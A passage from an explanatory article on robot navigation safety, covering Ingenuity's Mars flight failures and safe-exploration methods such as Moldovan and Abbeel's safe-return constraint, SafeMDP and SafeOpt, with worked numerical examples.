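4 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.13 metres

in that time. The software would therefore find each rock 13 centimetres from its predicted place and "correct" an estimate that had been right. The controller would then tilt the helicopter to cancel a movement that was not happening.

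In steady flight, this error would soon disappear, because once the base frame and the new picture have the same timing error, the measured distance between them is correct again. But the error returns whenever the helicopter changes its speed or tilt, and a false correction changes both. If the helicopter is rolling at 40 degrees per second, it tilts 1.3 degrees in a thirtieth of a second. From a height of 10 metres, this shifts the camera's view by 23 centimetres, which leads to more false corrections.

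Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, tilting more than 20 degrees at times, and its power use spiked. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target.

NASA credits this partly to the controller's stability margin, which is the amount of error a control loop can tolerate before its own corrections make the motion grow out of control. The warehouse cart can show how this works for errors in timing. If each reading of its distance d past the mark is τ seconds old, its usual speed command of −k·d becomes

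d′(t) = −k·d(t − τ)

where d′ is its speed and k is the gain. The result depends on k·τ:

- Below about 0.37 (1/e), the cart settles on the mark without swinging.
- Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), it overshoots and swings back and forth, but each swing is smaller than the last.
- Above 1.57, the swings grow.

With a gain of 1 per second, the cart can tolerate readings up to 1.57 seconds old. Raising the gain to 5 gets it to the mark faster but lowers that limit to 0.31 seconds. More tolerance for delay therefore usually means a slower response, for example to a gust of wind. Ingenuity's control loop was far more complicated, but its designers had also left room for timing errors, and earlier flights had not needed all of it.

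The landing procedure also helped. Once the helicopter's legs were within a metre of the ground, the software stopped using the camera and altimeter, because dust from the rotors might block their view and the software needed a smooth speed estimate to detect touchdown. On Flight 6, this also stopped the false corrections. The helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down at the intended speed. It was descending at about 1 metre per second, so it flew by dead reckoning for only about a second. In that time, a one-degree tilt error adds less than 7 centimetres per second to the sideways speed.

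### The repair and its limits

The team suspected that taking 13-megapixel colour photographs had overloaded the processor, so Ingenuity took none on Flights 7 and 8. According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), engineers then prepared an update to detect and correct wrong timestamps. Roumage and colleagues suggest that one picture took unusually long to process, the next one overtook it, and the software discarded the delayed picture. That would fit an overloaded processor and explain the lost picture, but it doesn't explain why the later timestamps stayed wrong.

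JPL's *NASA’s Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023) states that the repair worked for the next 46 flights, and that Flight 6 lost several pictures, not one. On 22 July 2023, during Flight 53, the camera system lost more pictures than the repair could handle. This triggered an emergency program, LAND_NOW, which landed the helicopter 74 seconds into a planned 136-second flight. In the original design, 50 missing camera results in a row, or about 1.7 seconds' worth at 30 a second, were enough to trigger an emergency landing.

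That landing could have gone badly if Flight 53 had taken place a few months earlier. An update in October 2022 let the helicopter divert to a safer landing spot if the ground below looked dangerous, including during emergency landings. Chief engineer Travis Brown writes in NASA's *The Long Wait* that the team found a "potentially fatal" interaction between diversions and emergency landings only a month before Flight 53. The team then prevented diversions during emergency landings. As with Waymo's school buses, the danger came from combining two useful features.

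### Leaving the design conditions

Ingenuity's first four flights began and ended on a flat, 10-by-10-metre airfield that the team had inspected for obstacles. After the fifth flight, NASA extended the mission, and the helicopter became a scout for the rover Perseverance. In that role, it flew over ground that its designers had not planned for.

Hills were one problem because the software assumed that the ground was flat. It could misread a change in the terrain as sideways movement, and the helicopter would then veer off course to correct for it. In November 2022 the team uploaded elevation maps of the area so that the software could distinguish terrain changes from actual movement, according to NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant*.

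Lack of texture was harder to deal with. The software looked for corner-like points that contrasted with their surroundings, and smooth sand has few of them. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes how the rover Opportunity had earlier crossed dunes where it was difficult or nearly impossible to find enough texture nearby for visual navigation. Ingenuity's planners also preferred routes over the smoothest, flattest ground because the altimeter worked poorly with large changes in height, but such ground can also have the fewest features to track.

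On 22 December 2023, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand that Ingenuity had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Brown later said the navigation system was "starting to struggle" by then, though no more than on some earlier flights. On Flight 71, the trouble caused an emergency landing. The helicopter hit the ground while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, SpaceNews reported from a team briefing. It bounced and ploughed through the sand but did not appear to be damaged.

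### Flight 72 and the accident investigation

Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and find out where it had landed. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered for 4.5 seconds and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds after take-off, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

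A descent from 12 metres at 1 metre per second takes about 12 seconds. If the software had to rely on dead reckoning all the way down, a tilt error of one degree would have pushed the helicopter's sideways speed past the limit of 0.5 metres per second after 8 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the software may also have matched some features wrongly, which could have produced larger errors sooner.

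JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the sequence that investigators consider most likely:

1. Navigation errors made the helicopter touch down with a high sideways speed.
2. It struck the slope of a sand ripple, which made it pitch and roll abruptly.
3. The fast-turning rotor had to follow this movement, which bent the blades beyond their design limits. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip.
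4. The damaged blades shook the rotor so hard that the rest of one blade tore off at the root.
5. The rotor then drew so much power that the helicopter lost communications.

Engineers first suspected that the blades had hit the ground. They dropped that explanation because all four had broken in much the same place, which a structural analysis identified as a weak point. Grip told CBS News in *Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs* that the slope was probably the steepest on which Ingenuity had landed.

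The evidence is better for the start of this sequence than for the end. Telemetry shows directly that the software ran out of features, but investigators had to use photographs and a little data to infer the order in which the parts broke. Grip said that several scenarios fit the evidence. Fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 might have made the blades break just before landing instead of after it. JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) put the loss of contact at about 1 metre above the surface, which would fit a break in the air, or one on the ground if the last second of data never reached the rover. Investigators also did not determine how much the slope had added to the navigation trouble.

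### Why the same safeguards did not work twice

Flight 6 went wrong over the kind of terrain its software was designed for. The ground had plenty of features, and the camera was taking good pictures of them. Engineers could look for the fault in the software and upload a repair. On Flight 72, the software apparently worked as written, but NASA acknowledges that its designers had not built it for such featureless terrain. To avoid the problem, the team would have needed either a better way of tracking bland ground or a route around the sand.

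The helicopter could not always take a detour, because it had to stay within radio range of Perseverance and the team ranked staying out of the rover's way above the helicopter's own safety. Flying beyond the design conditions was also a reasonable risk because the helicopter had already done its original job. If the team had stopped after five flights, it would have lost nearly three years of flying.

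The safeguards that saved Flight 6 could do little on Flight 72. A stability margin keeps the controller from overreacting, but it does not correct a wrong speed estimate. If the estimate is off by 1 metre per second, a perfectly stable controller that holds the estimated speed at zero lets the helicopter drift sideways at 1 metre per second. Ignoring the camera near the ground helped on Flight 6 because the camera data were misleading. On Flight 72, the software had already gone without good camera data for most of the descent over sand.

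The emergency landing had the same weakness. It worked on Flight 53, above a riverbed with fractured rock and pebbles. On Flight 71, the helicopter had to land because it could not measure its speed properly, but it needed that measurement to land safely.

### What a measure of confidence could have changed

A robot can estimate how far off its calculated position and speed might be. Ingenuity's software already counted the features it was tracking, and a Kalman filter normally keeps a running estimate of the uncertainty in its output. In principle, the software could have used these numbers to predict whether a landing would be safe.

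Suppose the tilt estimate typically errs by half a degree in each direction, and the camera stops helping as soon as the descent begins. The typical error in sideways speed after t seconds is then

σ = 3.7 × sin 0.5° × t ≈ 0.032·t

If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent in the two horizontal directions, the chance of landing faster than a limit v is

e^(−v²/(2σ²))

With the limit of 0.5 metres per second, the chance is about 44% for a descent from 12 metres but less than 1% from 5 metres. These inputs are made up and are not NASA's estimates. A robot that made this calculation might not have climbed so high over sand. But a lower hop would have shown less of the surroundings, and the team needed those pictures to locate the helicopter.

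On Flight 71, an earlier warning might have let the helicopter turn back towards pebbly ground while its estimate was still good, if it had enough battery and a plan for returning. Flight 72 began on the sand. The helicopter might have stopped its descent and climbed back to where it had last tracked enough features, but it would eventually have had to land on the same sand, so the only sure protection would have been to stay on the ground.

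A count of features would not have revealed the fault on Flight 6, because there were plenty. The growing differences between predicted and observed positions would have been a better sign, but they don't show which source is wrong. Hitomi's software rejected correct readings from its star tracker because they differed too much from its own estimate. On Flight 6, the camera was the source to doubt, but Ingenuity still had to fly 65 metres and descend 10 metres, and on dead reckoning alone it could easily have landed too fast. The later update corrected the timestamps, which was better than rejecting the pictures.

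### Navigation for later aircraft

The investigators recommended navigation systems that can handle terrain with few features. JPL has since tested new software called Extended Robust Aerial Autonomy on drones over the dunes of Death Valley. Roland Brockers, a JPL researcher, told Mars Daily that future vehicles should be able to fly over such areas without trouble. According to Cosmos Observatory, engineers also tested the software over dunes in the Mojave Desert and a rubble-strewn region called Mars Hill, to try it on both bland and well-textured ground.

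*Towards Robust Monocular Visual Odometry for Flying Robots on Planetary Missions* (2021) compared methods for tracking visual features on recordings from Mars-like desert in Morocco. Methods that compute a description of each feature and search for a match in the next picture were unreliable. Following small patches from picture to picture worked better. Ingenuity's software already did something similar, so switching to patch tracking would probably not have saved it.

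*Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) removes the assumption of flat ground for a proposed helicopter that would explore cliffs and craters. This addresses the shape of the terrain more than its lack of texture. *MARTIAN* (2026) describes a simulator that turns pictures and maps from an orbiting camera into large sets of training images for navigation software. These images can cover many more landscapes than Ingenuity crossed, but pictures from orbit are too coarse to show the pebbles that a low-flying helicopter tracks.

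NASA's next Mars helicopters may need these improvements from their first flight. The SkyFall mission is due to launch three of them in December 2028 (JPL, *NASA's SkyFall Helicopters at Work*), although some experts question the decision to send them on NASA's first nuclear rocket (David, 2026, *A shotgun marriage*). The helicopters will start flying in mid-air as they arrive, so they cannot begin on an inspected airfield as Ingenuity did. NASA is looking for a flat, low-lying landing area with few obstacles, which would reduce the risk from slopes and rocks. But if the area is flat because sand covers it, the helicopters will have to track ground with few visual features on their first descent.

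## Exploring only where the robot can return: the simulated Mars rover of 2012

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) proposed that a robot should explore only where it can probably get back. The rule was meant to keep robots out of places like the sand where Ingenuity came down more than a decade later and could not safely leave. People often learn this way. A beginner with a model helicopter stays so low at first that switching off the motor would still land it safely, and a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift.

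### Why ordinary exploration methods get robots stuck

Ordinary exploration methods send a robot towards whatever it knows least about. R-max, for example, plans in the robot's current model of the world but adds a bonus to every move the robot doesn't know well enough, so the robot keeps heading for unfamiliar places until none are left. Researchers have proved that such methods learn efficiently, but most of the proofs assume that the world is ergodic. In an ergodic world, the robot can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so it can eventually undo any mistake.

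A helicopter's environment is not ergodic, because no sequence of motor commands will repair the helicopter after a crash. Without ergodicity, the proofs no longer apply. The methods can also explore badly, since a rover stuck in a crater learns nothing about the plain above it.

Demanding a certain return would rule out almost every outing, because there is nearly always some small chance of disaster. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the operator choose a safety level δ between 0 and 1. Let πₒ be the policy for exploring and s₀ the home state. The exploring policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy πᵣ, a policy for getting back home, such that

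Eᵦ[ P(robot reaches s₀ | πₒ until time T, then πᵣ) ] ≥ δ

T is the moment when the operator recalls the robot, perhaps because fuel is running low. The chance of a recall is 1 − γ at every step, so with γ = 0.999 the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. The belief β gives a probability to each possible world, and Eᵦ is the average over those worlds.

Suppose a rover's model gives a 90% probability that the ground ahead is firm. The return policy brings the rover back 99% of the time on firm ground and 50% of the time on soft ground. The overall probability of return is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94, so the outing meets a safety level of 0.90 but not one of 0.98.

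### Three simpler definitions that fail

The danger of an action can depend on how often a robot does it, so listing the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest doesn't always work. If a rover has a 10% chance of sliding into a crater each time it crosses a slope, it has a 90% chance of surviving one crossing but only a 35% chance of surviving ten, so the slope can't simply be listed as safe or unsafe. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two plans start with the same action in the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, while the other repeats a risky action until the robot is certain to end up in a trap.

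δ-safety also requires a single return policy that works well enough on average across all the possible worlds. Suppose a search robot goes through a one-way door into a corridor with two exits. One exit leads home and the other into a sealed room, but the robot doesn't know which is which. In either case some return policy would work, so the trip would count as perfectly safe if the definition only required that one exist. But the robot still has to pick an exit, and half the time it will pick the wrong one.

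The third shortcut is to average the possible worlds into one model and then plan as if that model were true. Suppose a rover drives down into a hollow with only one slope leading out. In one of two equally likely worlds the slope is firm and climbing it always works, and in the other it is soft and climbing it never works. The true chance of getting out is 0.5, however often the rover tries. In the averaged model, each attempt works with probability 0.5, so the chance of getting out within n attempts is

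1 − 0.5ⁿ

This gives 0.75 for two attempts and 0.984 for six, which would pass a safety level of 0.98. The averaged model treats the attempts as independent, but their outcome was fixed before the rover arrived, so if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

### Why the exact test is too hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

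Their proof turns one of these puzzles, called 3SAT, into a return trip. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of conditions with three alternatives each, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". Solving it means determining whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. In the return trip, a robot has dropped down a chute and can only get back through a row of rooms, one for each condition. Each room has three doors, one for each alternative, and a door opens only if its alternative is true. The robot treats all settings as equally likely. It has some chance of getting home only if at least one setting opens a door in every room, so anyone who can tell whether the robot has a chance can also solve the puzzle. With 50 switches, there are about 10¹⁵ settings.

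The trip is hard to assess because one switch can control doors in several rooms. But a robot can't ignore such links between places, because it needs them to explore safely. A rover that finds soft sand in one place should expect more nearby. If it treated every patch as unrelated, it could only learn about a patch by driving onto it.

### A stricter test that a computer can solve

The 2012 algorithm avoids the exact test by using a stricter one. It does plan in the averaged model, but it subtracts a penalty whenever the robot is unsure how likely a move is to work. For action a in state s, the correction is

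σ(s, a) = Σ Eᵦ[ min(0, P(s′) − P̄(s′)) ]

where the sum runs over all the states s′ in which the robot might end up. P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ in one possible world, and P̄(s′) is its average over all of them. The correction is never positive.

In the hollow, an attempt to climb reaches the top with probability 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the average is 0.5. The difference is +0.5 in the first world, which counts as 0, and −0.5 in the second, so this outcome contributes −0.25 on average. Staying in the hollow contributes another −0.25, which makes the correction −0.5 for each attempt. If v is the corrected chance of getting home for a rover that keeps trying, then

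v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v

The solution is v = 0, which is much too pessimistic because the true chance is 0.5, but the estimate no longer rises towards 1 with every attempt. A correction half as large would have given exactly 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel likewise found that the correction in their terrain experiments was twice as large as necessary.

If the rover knew that each attempt was a separate coin toss, P(s′) would be 0.5 in every possible world and the correction would be zero. Trying up to n times would then be a good plan, with a true success rate of 1 − 0.5ⁿ. The correction therefore penalizes only the rover's uncertainty about the world, not randomness whose odds it knows.

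Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected figure is never higher than the true chance of return under the robot's belief. Any policy that passes the stricter test is therefore δ-safe, although the test also rejects some policies that are safe. After every move, the robot updates its belief and plans again in two steps:

1. It finds the best return policy. For each state s, this gives v(s), the highest corrected chance of getting home from there. This is an ordinary MDP problem with a reward of 1 for reaching home and a penalty for each uncertain move on the way.
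2. It finds the exploring policy that collects the largest bonus while keeping the corrected chance of return at δ or above:

E[ Σ γᵗ·((1 − γ)·v(sₜ) + γ·σ(sₜ, aₜ)) ] ≥ δ

Here γᵗ·(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t, and the σ term penalises uncertain moves on the way out. The algorithm computes the return policy first because it needs v(s) to judge where the robot may explore. Both steps are linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The best exploring policy sometimes chooses between actions at random, which made the simulated robot wander, so the algorithm takes the safest of the proposed actions.

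The guarantee applies to each plan separately rather than to the whole expedition, because the algorithm treats the robot's current position as home each time it plans. If δ were 0.98, the first move of every plan carried the full 2% risk allowed, and these risks were independent, the robot would have about an even chance of getting back to its original starting point after 34 moves. Most moves carry far less risk, but an operator who wants the rover back at its lander would have to keep the lander as home throughout.

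### Results on small grids

The first experiments used a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5, each equally likely at the start. The robot could move to any of the eight neighbouring squares unless the new square was more than one level higher. It could therefore drop from any height but not always climb back. When it entered a square, it saw the heights of all the squares around it.

On one map, the safe explorer rejected a move because it knew of no way back, then saw more of the map and found that the move was safe. On another, a move was safe with a probability of 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. The robot refused this move at δ = 1.0. It should have accepted the move at δ = 0.8 but did so only at 0.6 or below, because the correction doubled the estimated risk from 20% to 40%.

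Moldovan and Abbeel also compared the explorers on random grids of 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 squares, with walls on 20%, 40% or 60% of the squares on average. They ran 1,000 trials for the smallest grids and 20 for the largest. The safe explorer uncovered more of the map than either the original R-max or a version they had adapted for a robot that can see neighbouring squares. The other explorers uncovered less because they kept dropping into places they couldn't leave.

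### Results on Martian terrain

The larger experiment simulated a rover like Curiosity, from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory mission, on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars. The heights came from images taken from orbit and were accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into 5,000 squares, each 20 metres across. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Between neighbouring squares, it could descend up to 20 metres but climb only 1.7, so it could not directly reverse many of its moves.

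The rover used the map from orbit as its initial estimate of the heights, then measured them more precisely as it drove. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The score was how much the rover reduced the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

| Exploration method | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
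| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The safe rover learned more than twice as much even at the strictest safety level in the table, and eleven times as much at a level of 0.70. A level of 1.0 was impossible because the map from orbit was too uncertain. Moldovan and Abbeel also tried planning in the averaged model without the correction. At a supposed safety level of 0.98, that rover did as badly as the unconstrained one, so the mistake in the example of the hollow also matters on realistic terrain.

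These results show that a return requirement can help a robot explore, but the scores measure only what the rover learned, not how often it could actually have returned. There is also only one score for each safety level, so some of the differences may be due to luck. Slopes were the only hazard in the simulation, whereas a rover on the real Mars could also get stuck in soft sand on level ground.

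Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Online Planning of Uncertain MDPs under Temporal Tasks and Safe-Return Constraints*, later used the same correction for a simulated rescue vehicle in a burnt forest and measured its chance of return directly. The vehicle started with a coarse aerial map and had to find injured people and bring them to a base. In 100 runs on the smallest map, its measured chance of return was 0.87 with the return constraint, above the required 0.8, and 0.1 without it. The vehicle also completed its task more reliably with the constraint (0.92 compared with 0.3), because it could not rescue people if it got stuck in a valley.

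### The computing cost

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, object that the 2012 method has to solve a large linear program at every step, which takes a lot of computation even for small problems. A few seconds of planning would hardly matter for this rover, because it needs more than 16 minutes to drive 20 metres. But the amount of computation grows with the number of states. A map made of 20-metre squares can easily miss a rock or ditch, and using one-metre squares instead would turn the 5,000 states into two million. A robot arm with six joints and ten positions for each joint has a million states.

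SafeMDP, the method that Turchetta and colleagues propose, reduces the computing needed for the return check by separating it from the question of which ground is safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the same separation with a much faster way of updating what the robot knows. On a 40 × 40 grid from the same crater region, their exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an earlier method of the same family. Both SafeMDP and the newer method assume that every move takes the robot to the intended square, so the robot only has to look for a path home across safe squares. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) relaxes this assumption for robots whose wheels may slip, using a return check that still leaves the robot a way back after one unlucky move.

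Another approach is to plan in stages. Guo, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Motion Planning under Probabilistic Temporal Tasks and Safe-Return Constraints*, first work out how to travel between the few places that matter for the task, such as charging stations and the base, and then plan the mission using only those places. The staged method solved their largest simulated planetary mission, which had three million possible transitions between states, in about a minute, while the direct method ran out of memory or time. In smaller problems, where the researchers could compare the two, the staged plans were at most about 5% worse than the best ones. The method reduces the computation needed to plan a safe return, but it requires the transition probabilities in advance, so it doesn't help a robot that is still learning what the ground is like.

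### The need for a prior belief

The safety level is an average over the robot's beliefs about the terrain, so it can be wrong if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a rover assigns a 99% probability to a plain being firm because it looks smooth from orbit. If a thin crust covers deep dust, the rover can drive onto the plain with a calculated safety of 0.98 and never leave it. Observations along the way help only if the rover makes them before it gets stuck.

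A robot can also learn from experience which places it can leave. In *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), a robot learns one policy for its task and another for returning to its starting position. Before each action, the robot estimates how well the return policy would work afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the robot cancels the action and the return policy takes over. Unlike a backup policy that designers trust in advance, this return policy starts out untrained.

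The method worked for simulated robots with far more complicated movements than a rover on a grid. A robot that learned to push a puck needed half as many manual resets (a person putting everything back in place) as one that learned only the task. A running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But the robot learns which actions are irreversible partly by taking them, and somebody then has to rescue it. That is acceptable in a simulator or a laboratory, but not on Mars, where nobody can reach the rover.

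SafeMDP and the method of Murali and colleagues need less detailed prior knowledge, but they do need some. The robot must start on ground known to be safe, and it must be given a limit on how quickly safety can change from one place to the next. Turchetta and colleagues point out that without any prior knowledge, no method can ensure that every state the robot visits is safe. If firm ground could turn into a pit without warning, the robot could not tell from what it had already seen whether the next step was safe.

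### People near the robot

The return requirement protects only the robot. The warehouse cart from the first section could run over someone's foot and still meet the requirement by driving back to its dock.

In principle, designers could include people's condition in the state. The cart could then never return to its home state after injuring someone, because the foot would still be broken. But the designers would have to choose carefully which changes count, because a delivery robot whose home state included the parcel on board could never deliver it.

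Adding a separate constraint is simpler. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can also limit the probability of leaving a set of states and actions marked as safe, alongside the return requirement. In an earlier workshop paper, they suggest this for machines simple enough for an expert to write the set down. An experienced pilot, for instance, could give the ranges of tilt, position and speed from which a model helicopter would still land safely with its controls shut off. Writing down every safe combination of a cart's movements and the positions of the people around it is much harder.

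Guo and colleagues also treat the two requirements separately. They put rules such as avoiding obstacles into the description of the robot's task and use the return constraint only to keep the robot from getting trapped. In their hardware test, a small vehicle carried simulated victims through a 5-by-4-metre mock office and kept a way back to its base, but no people were walking about in the office.

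## Predicting which ground is safe before entering it

A rover can plan a way home only across ground it can drive on, and it has to judge that ground before driving onto it. Wachi, Sui and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (2018) that if a rover's wheels slip badly at one spot, they will probably slip a metre away too. SafeMDP, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, relies on this similarity between nearby places to decide which new ones a robot may enter.

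### Judging a place from measurements nearby

The simplest approach is to assume a limit on how fast the ground can change. Let the slope margin be the number of degrees by which the ground is flatter than the steepest slope the rover may drive on. With a limit of 25 degrees, ground that slopes at 13 degrees has a margin of 12. Now assume that the margin can change by at most 5 degrees per metre. This figure is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change with distance. If the margin under the rover is at least 12 degrees, the margin at a distance of d metres is at least

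12 − 5·d

This stays at or above zero up to

d = 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 metres

The rover can therefore certify all the ground within 2.4 metres without visiting it. On a map of one-metre squares, that covers the 20 nearest squares. If the rover then drives 2 metres and still finds a margin of 9 degrees, it can certify another 1.8 metres from there. If the margin has shrunk as fast as the limit allows, to 2 degrees, the rover can certify only another 0.4 metres, which adds no new ground in that direction.

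A Gaussian process gives a more detailed estimate. It is a statistical model that turns nearby measurements into a prediction with an error band for every other place. The designer chooses a formula, called a kernel, for how strongly the values at two places are correlated. A common choice is

ρ = e^(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the places and ℓ, the length scale, is roughly the distance over which the ground stays similar. Say the model initially expects a margin of 0 degrees everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10. Once the rover has measured a margin of exactly 12 degrees, the prediction at a distance d is 12·ρ, with a standard deviation of 10·√(1 − ρ²). A length scale of 5 metres gives these values:

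| Distance | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11.8° | 2.0° | 7.8° |
| 2 m | 11.1° | 3.8° | 3.4° |
| 3 m | 10.0° | 5.5° | −1.0° |
| 10 m | 1.6° | 9.9° | −18.2° |

If the rover enters only places where the last column is zero or more, it can go about 2.8 metres. Doubling the length scale would double that distance, even with no new measurements.

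### How SafeMDP explores

SafeMDP needs a safe seed, which is a place or group of places that someone already knows to be safe, such as the flat ground around a lander. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. It certifies new places. For each place in its safe set, it takes the lower end of the error band and subtracts the Lipschitz constant times the distance to the new place. The result must still meet the safety threshold.
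2. It tests whether it can get there and back. A certified place joins the safe set only if the robot can reach it in one move from the set and can return to the set across certified ground.
3. It chooses where to measure. It considers only the safe places where a good reading could certify new ground, and picks the one with the widest error band.
4. It drives there by the shortest safe route, takes a measurement and updates the Gaussian process.

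A patch of level ground surrounded by steep slopes fails the test of whether the robot can reach it safely. The level floor of a crater may pass that test but fail the test of whether the robot can get back out.

The third step keeps the robot from wasting measurements. If the error band at some safe place runs from 12 to 16 degrees, the lower end certifies ground up to 2.4 metres away, but a reading of 16 would certify ground up to 3.2 metres away. That would add squares 3 metres away, so the place is worth measuring. Measuring in the middle of a certified plain is no use, even where the band is wider, because no reading there could add new ground. The robot stops when the bands at all the places that could add ground are narrower than a chosen accuracy.

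Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe place and eventually certifies all the ground it could safely reach, up to the chosen accuracy. For this the error band must extend √β standard deviations to each side of the prediction, where

β = 2B + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ)

Here t counts the measurements, B limits how rough the safety measure can be, and γ is the most information that t measurements could provide. For the first measurement, with δ = 5% and γ = 1, β is already above 8,000, so the band extends about 90 standard deviations to each side. With a band that wide, the rover in the table could certify only the next 7 centimetres as safe.

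### The test on Martian terrain

In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which by their formula gives a band of only 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, the true value lies below the band about 8% of the time. They also certified places directly from the Gaussian process, as in the table above, and used the Lipschitz constant only to choose where to measure. The experiments therefore test a much less conservative method than the one in the proof.

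The simulated rover explored a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, mapped from orbit in one-metre squares. Moldovan and Abbeel used 20-metre squares in their 2012 experiment. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave, and a hill too steep to climb. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the method allowed only 25, which is a rise of 47 centimetres per metre. Any descent counted as safe, no matter how steep, although a real rover might tip over on the way down. Only the return test could therefore keep the rover out of the crater.

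Each version ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Covered over 80% of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe move |
| No return test | Soon got stuck with no safe route to its next target |
| No safety test | Crossed the crater's rim and later attempted an unsafe move |
| No preference for places that could certify new ground | Stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area |
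| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The return test was useless without the safety test because the rover's model of its own movements treated Mars as flat. In that model every square led to its neighbours, so there always seemed to be a way back. Only the safety test showed that some moves were too steep.

This comparison is good evidence that a robot needs both tests, but weaker evidence that SafeMDP would be safe elsewhere. It covers only one area, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage. In a simulator, a researcher can shorten the length scale after the rover falls into the crater, but nobody can do that with a rover on Mars.

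### Tuning a real quadrotor

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, which searches cautiously through a program's settings instead of terrain. Engineers usually tune these settings by hand on the real robot, according to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016). An automatic search can save them this work, but it may try a setting that makes the robot crash.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified SafeOpt to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. Its controller computed how far to tilt from two gains:

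tilt = k₁ × (distance from target) + k₂ × speed

The search could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to crash the drone. The search started with both gains at −0.4, which kept the drone stable but made it fly poorly.

In each experiment the drone had to move 1 metre sideways, and its score depended on how it flew over 5 seconds. A Gaussian process predicted the scores of untested pairs of gains. SafeOpt tried a new pair only if its predicted score, minus two standard deviations, was above a threshold. The threshold had to be below the initial controller's score, because otherwise SafeOpt would have had no margin for certifying any neighbouring pair as safe. A rover parked on the steepest slope it may use has a similar lack of margin. Unlike a rover, the drone could switch between any two pairs of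 gains between flights, so SafeOpt did not need a return test.

After 30 experiments, the search had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, without ever trying a pair that scored below the threshold. The early flights used gains close to the initial pair. Later flights used a wider range of gains to enlarge the safe region, and the last ones concentrated on the best part of it. An ordinary search of this kind would have started with both gains at 0.1, where its prediction was least certain. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that these gains make the drone unstable, though they do not report flying it with them.

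Even if the thirty flights had been independent, a run without failures would only rule out failure rates above about 10%. "Safe" also meant only scoring above the threshold. That is a reasonable stand-in for not crashing, because an unstable drone usually scores badly within a few seconds, but the score would not reflect a wall or a person just beyond the target.

### Looking for reward as well as safe ground

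SafeMDP only maps safe ground, but a Mars rover also has scientific work to do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) extends SafeMDP to a robot that also seeks reward. Its method, SNO-MDP, first enlarges the safe set in the same way, then collects reward inside it.

Deciding when to switch from exploring to collecting rewards is difficult. Mapping every safe square takes a long time, and many of those squares may be worthless. The rover therefore plans as if every place that might be safe is safe and has the highest plausible reward, while the ground it has already certified has the lowest. These assumptions favour exploration as much as possible, so if the best plan still stays on certified ground, the rover stops exploring and starts collecting. A more practical version also weights each uncertain place by its probability of being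 safe. It loses the proof that the reward will be close to the best possible but keeps the same safety guarantee.

Wachi and Sui tested the methods on 40 by 30 squares of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. The table gives each method's reward as a share of what a rover would collect if it knew all the hazards and rewards in advance:

| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stop | 81% |
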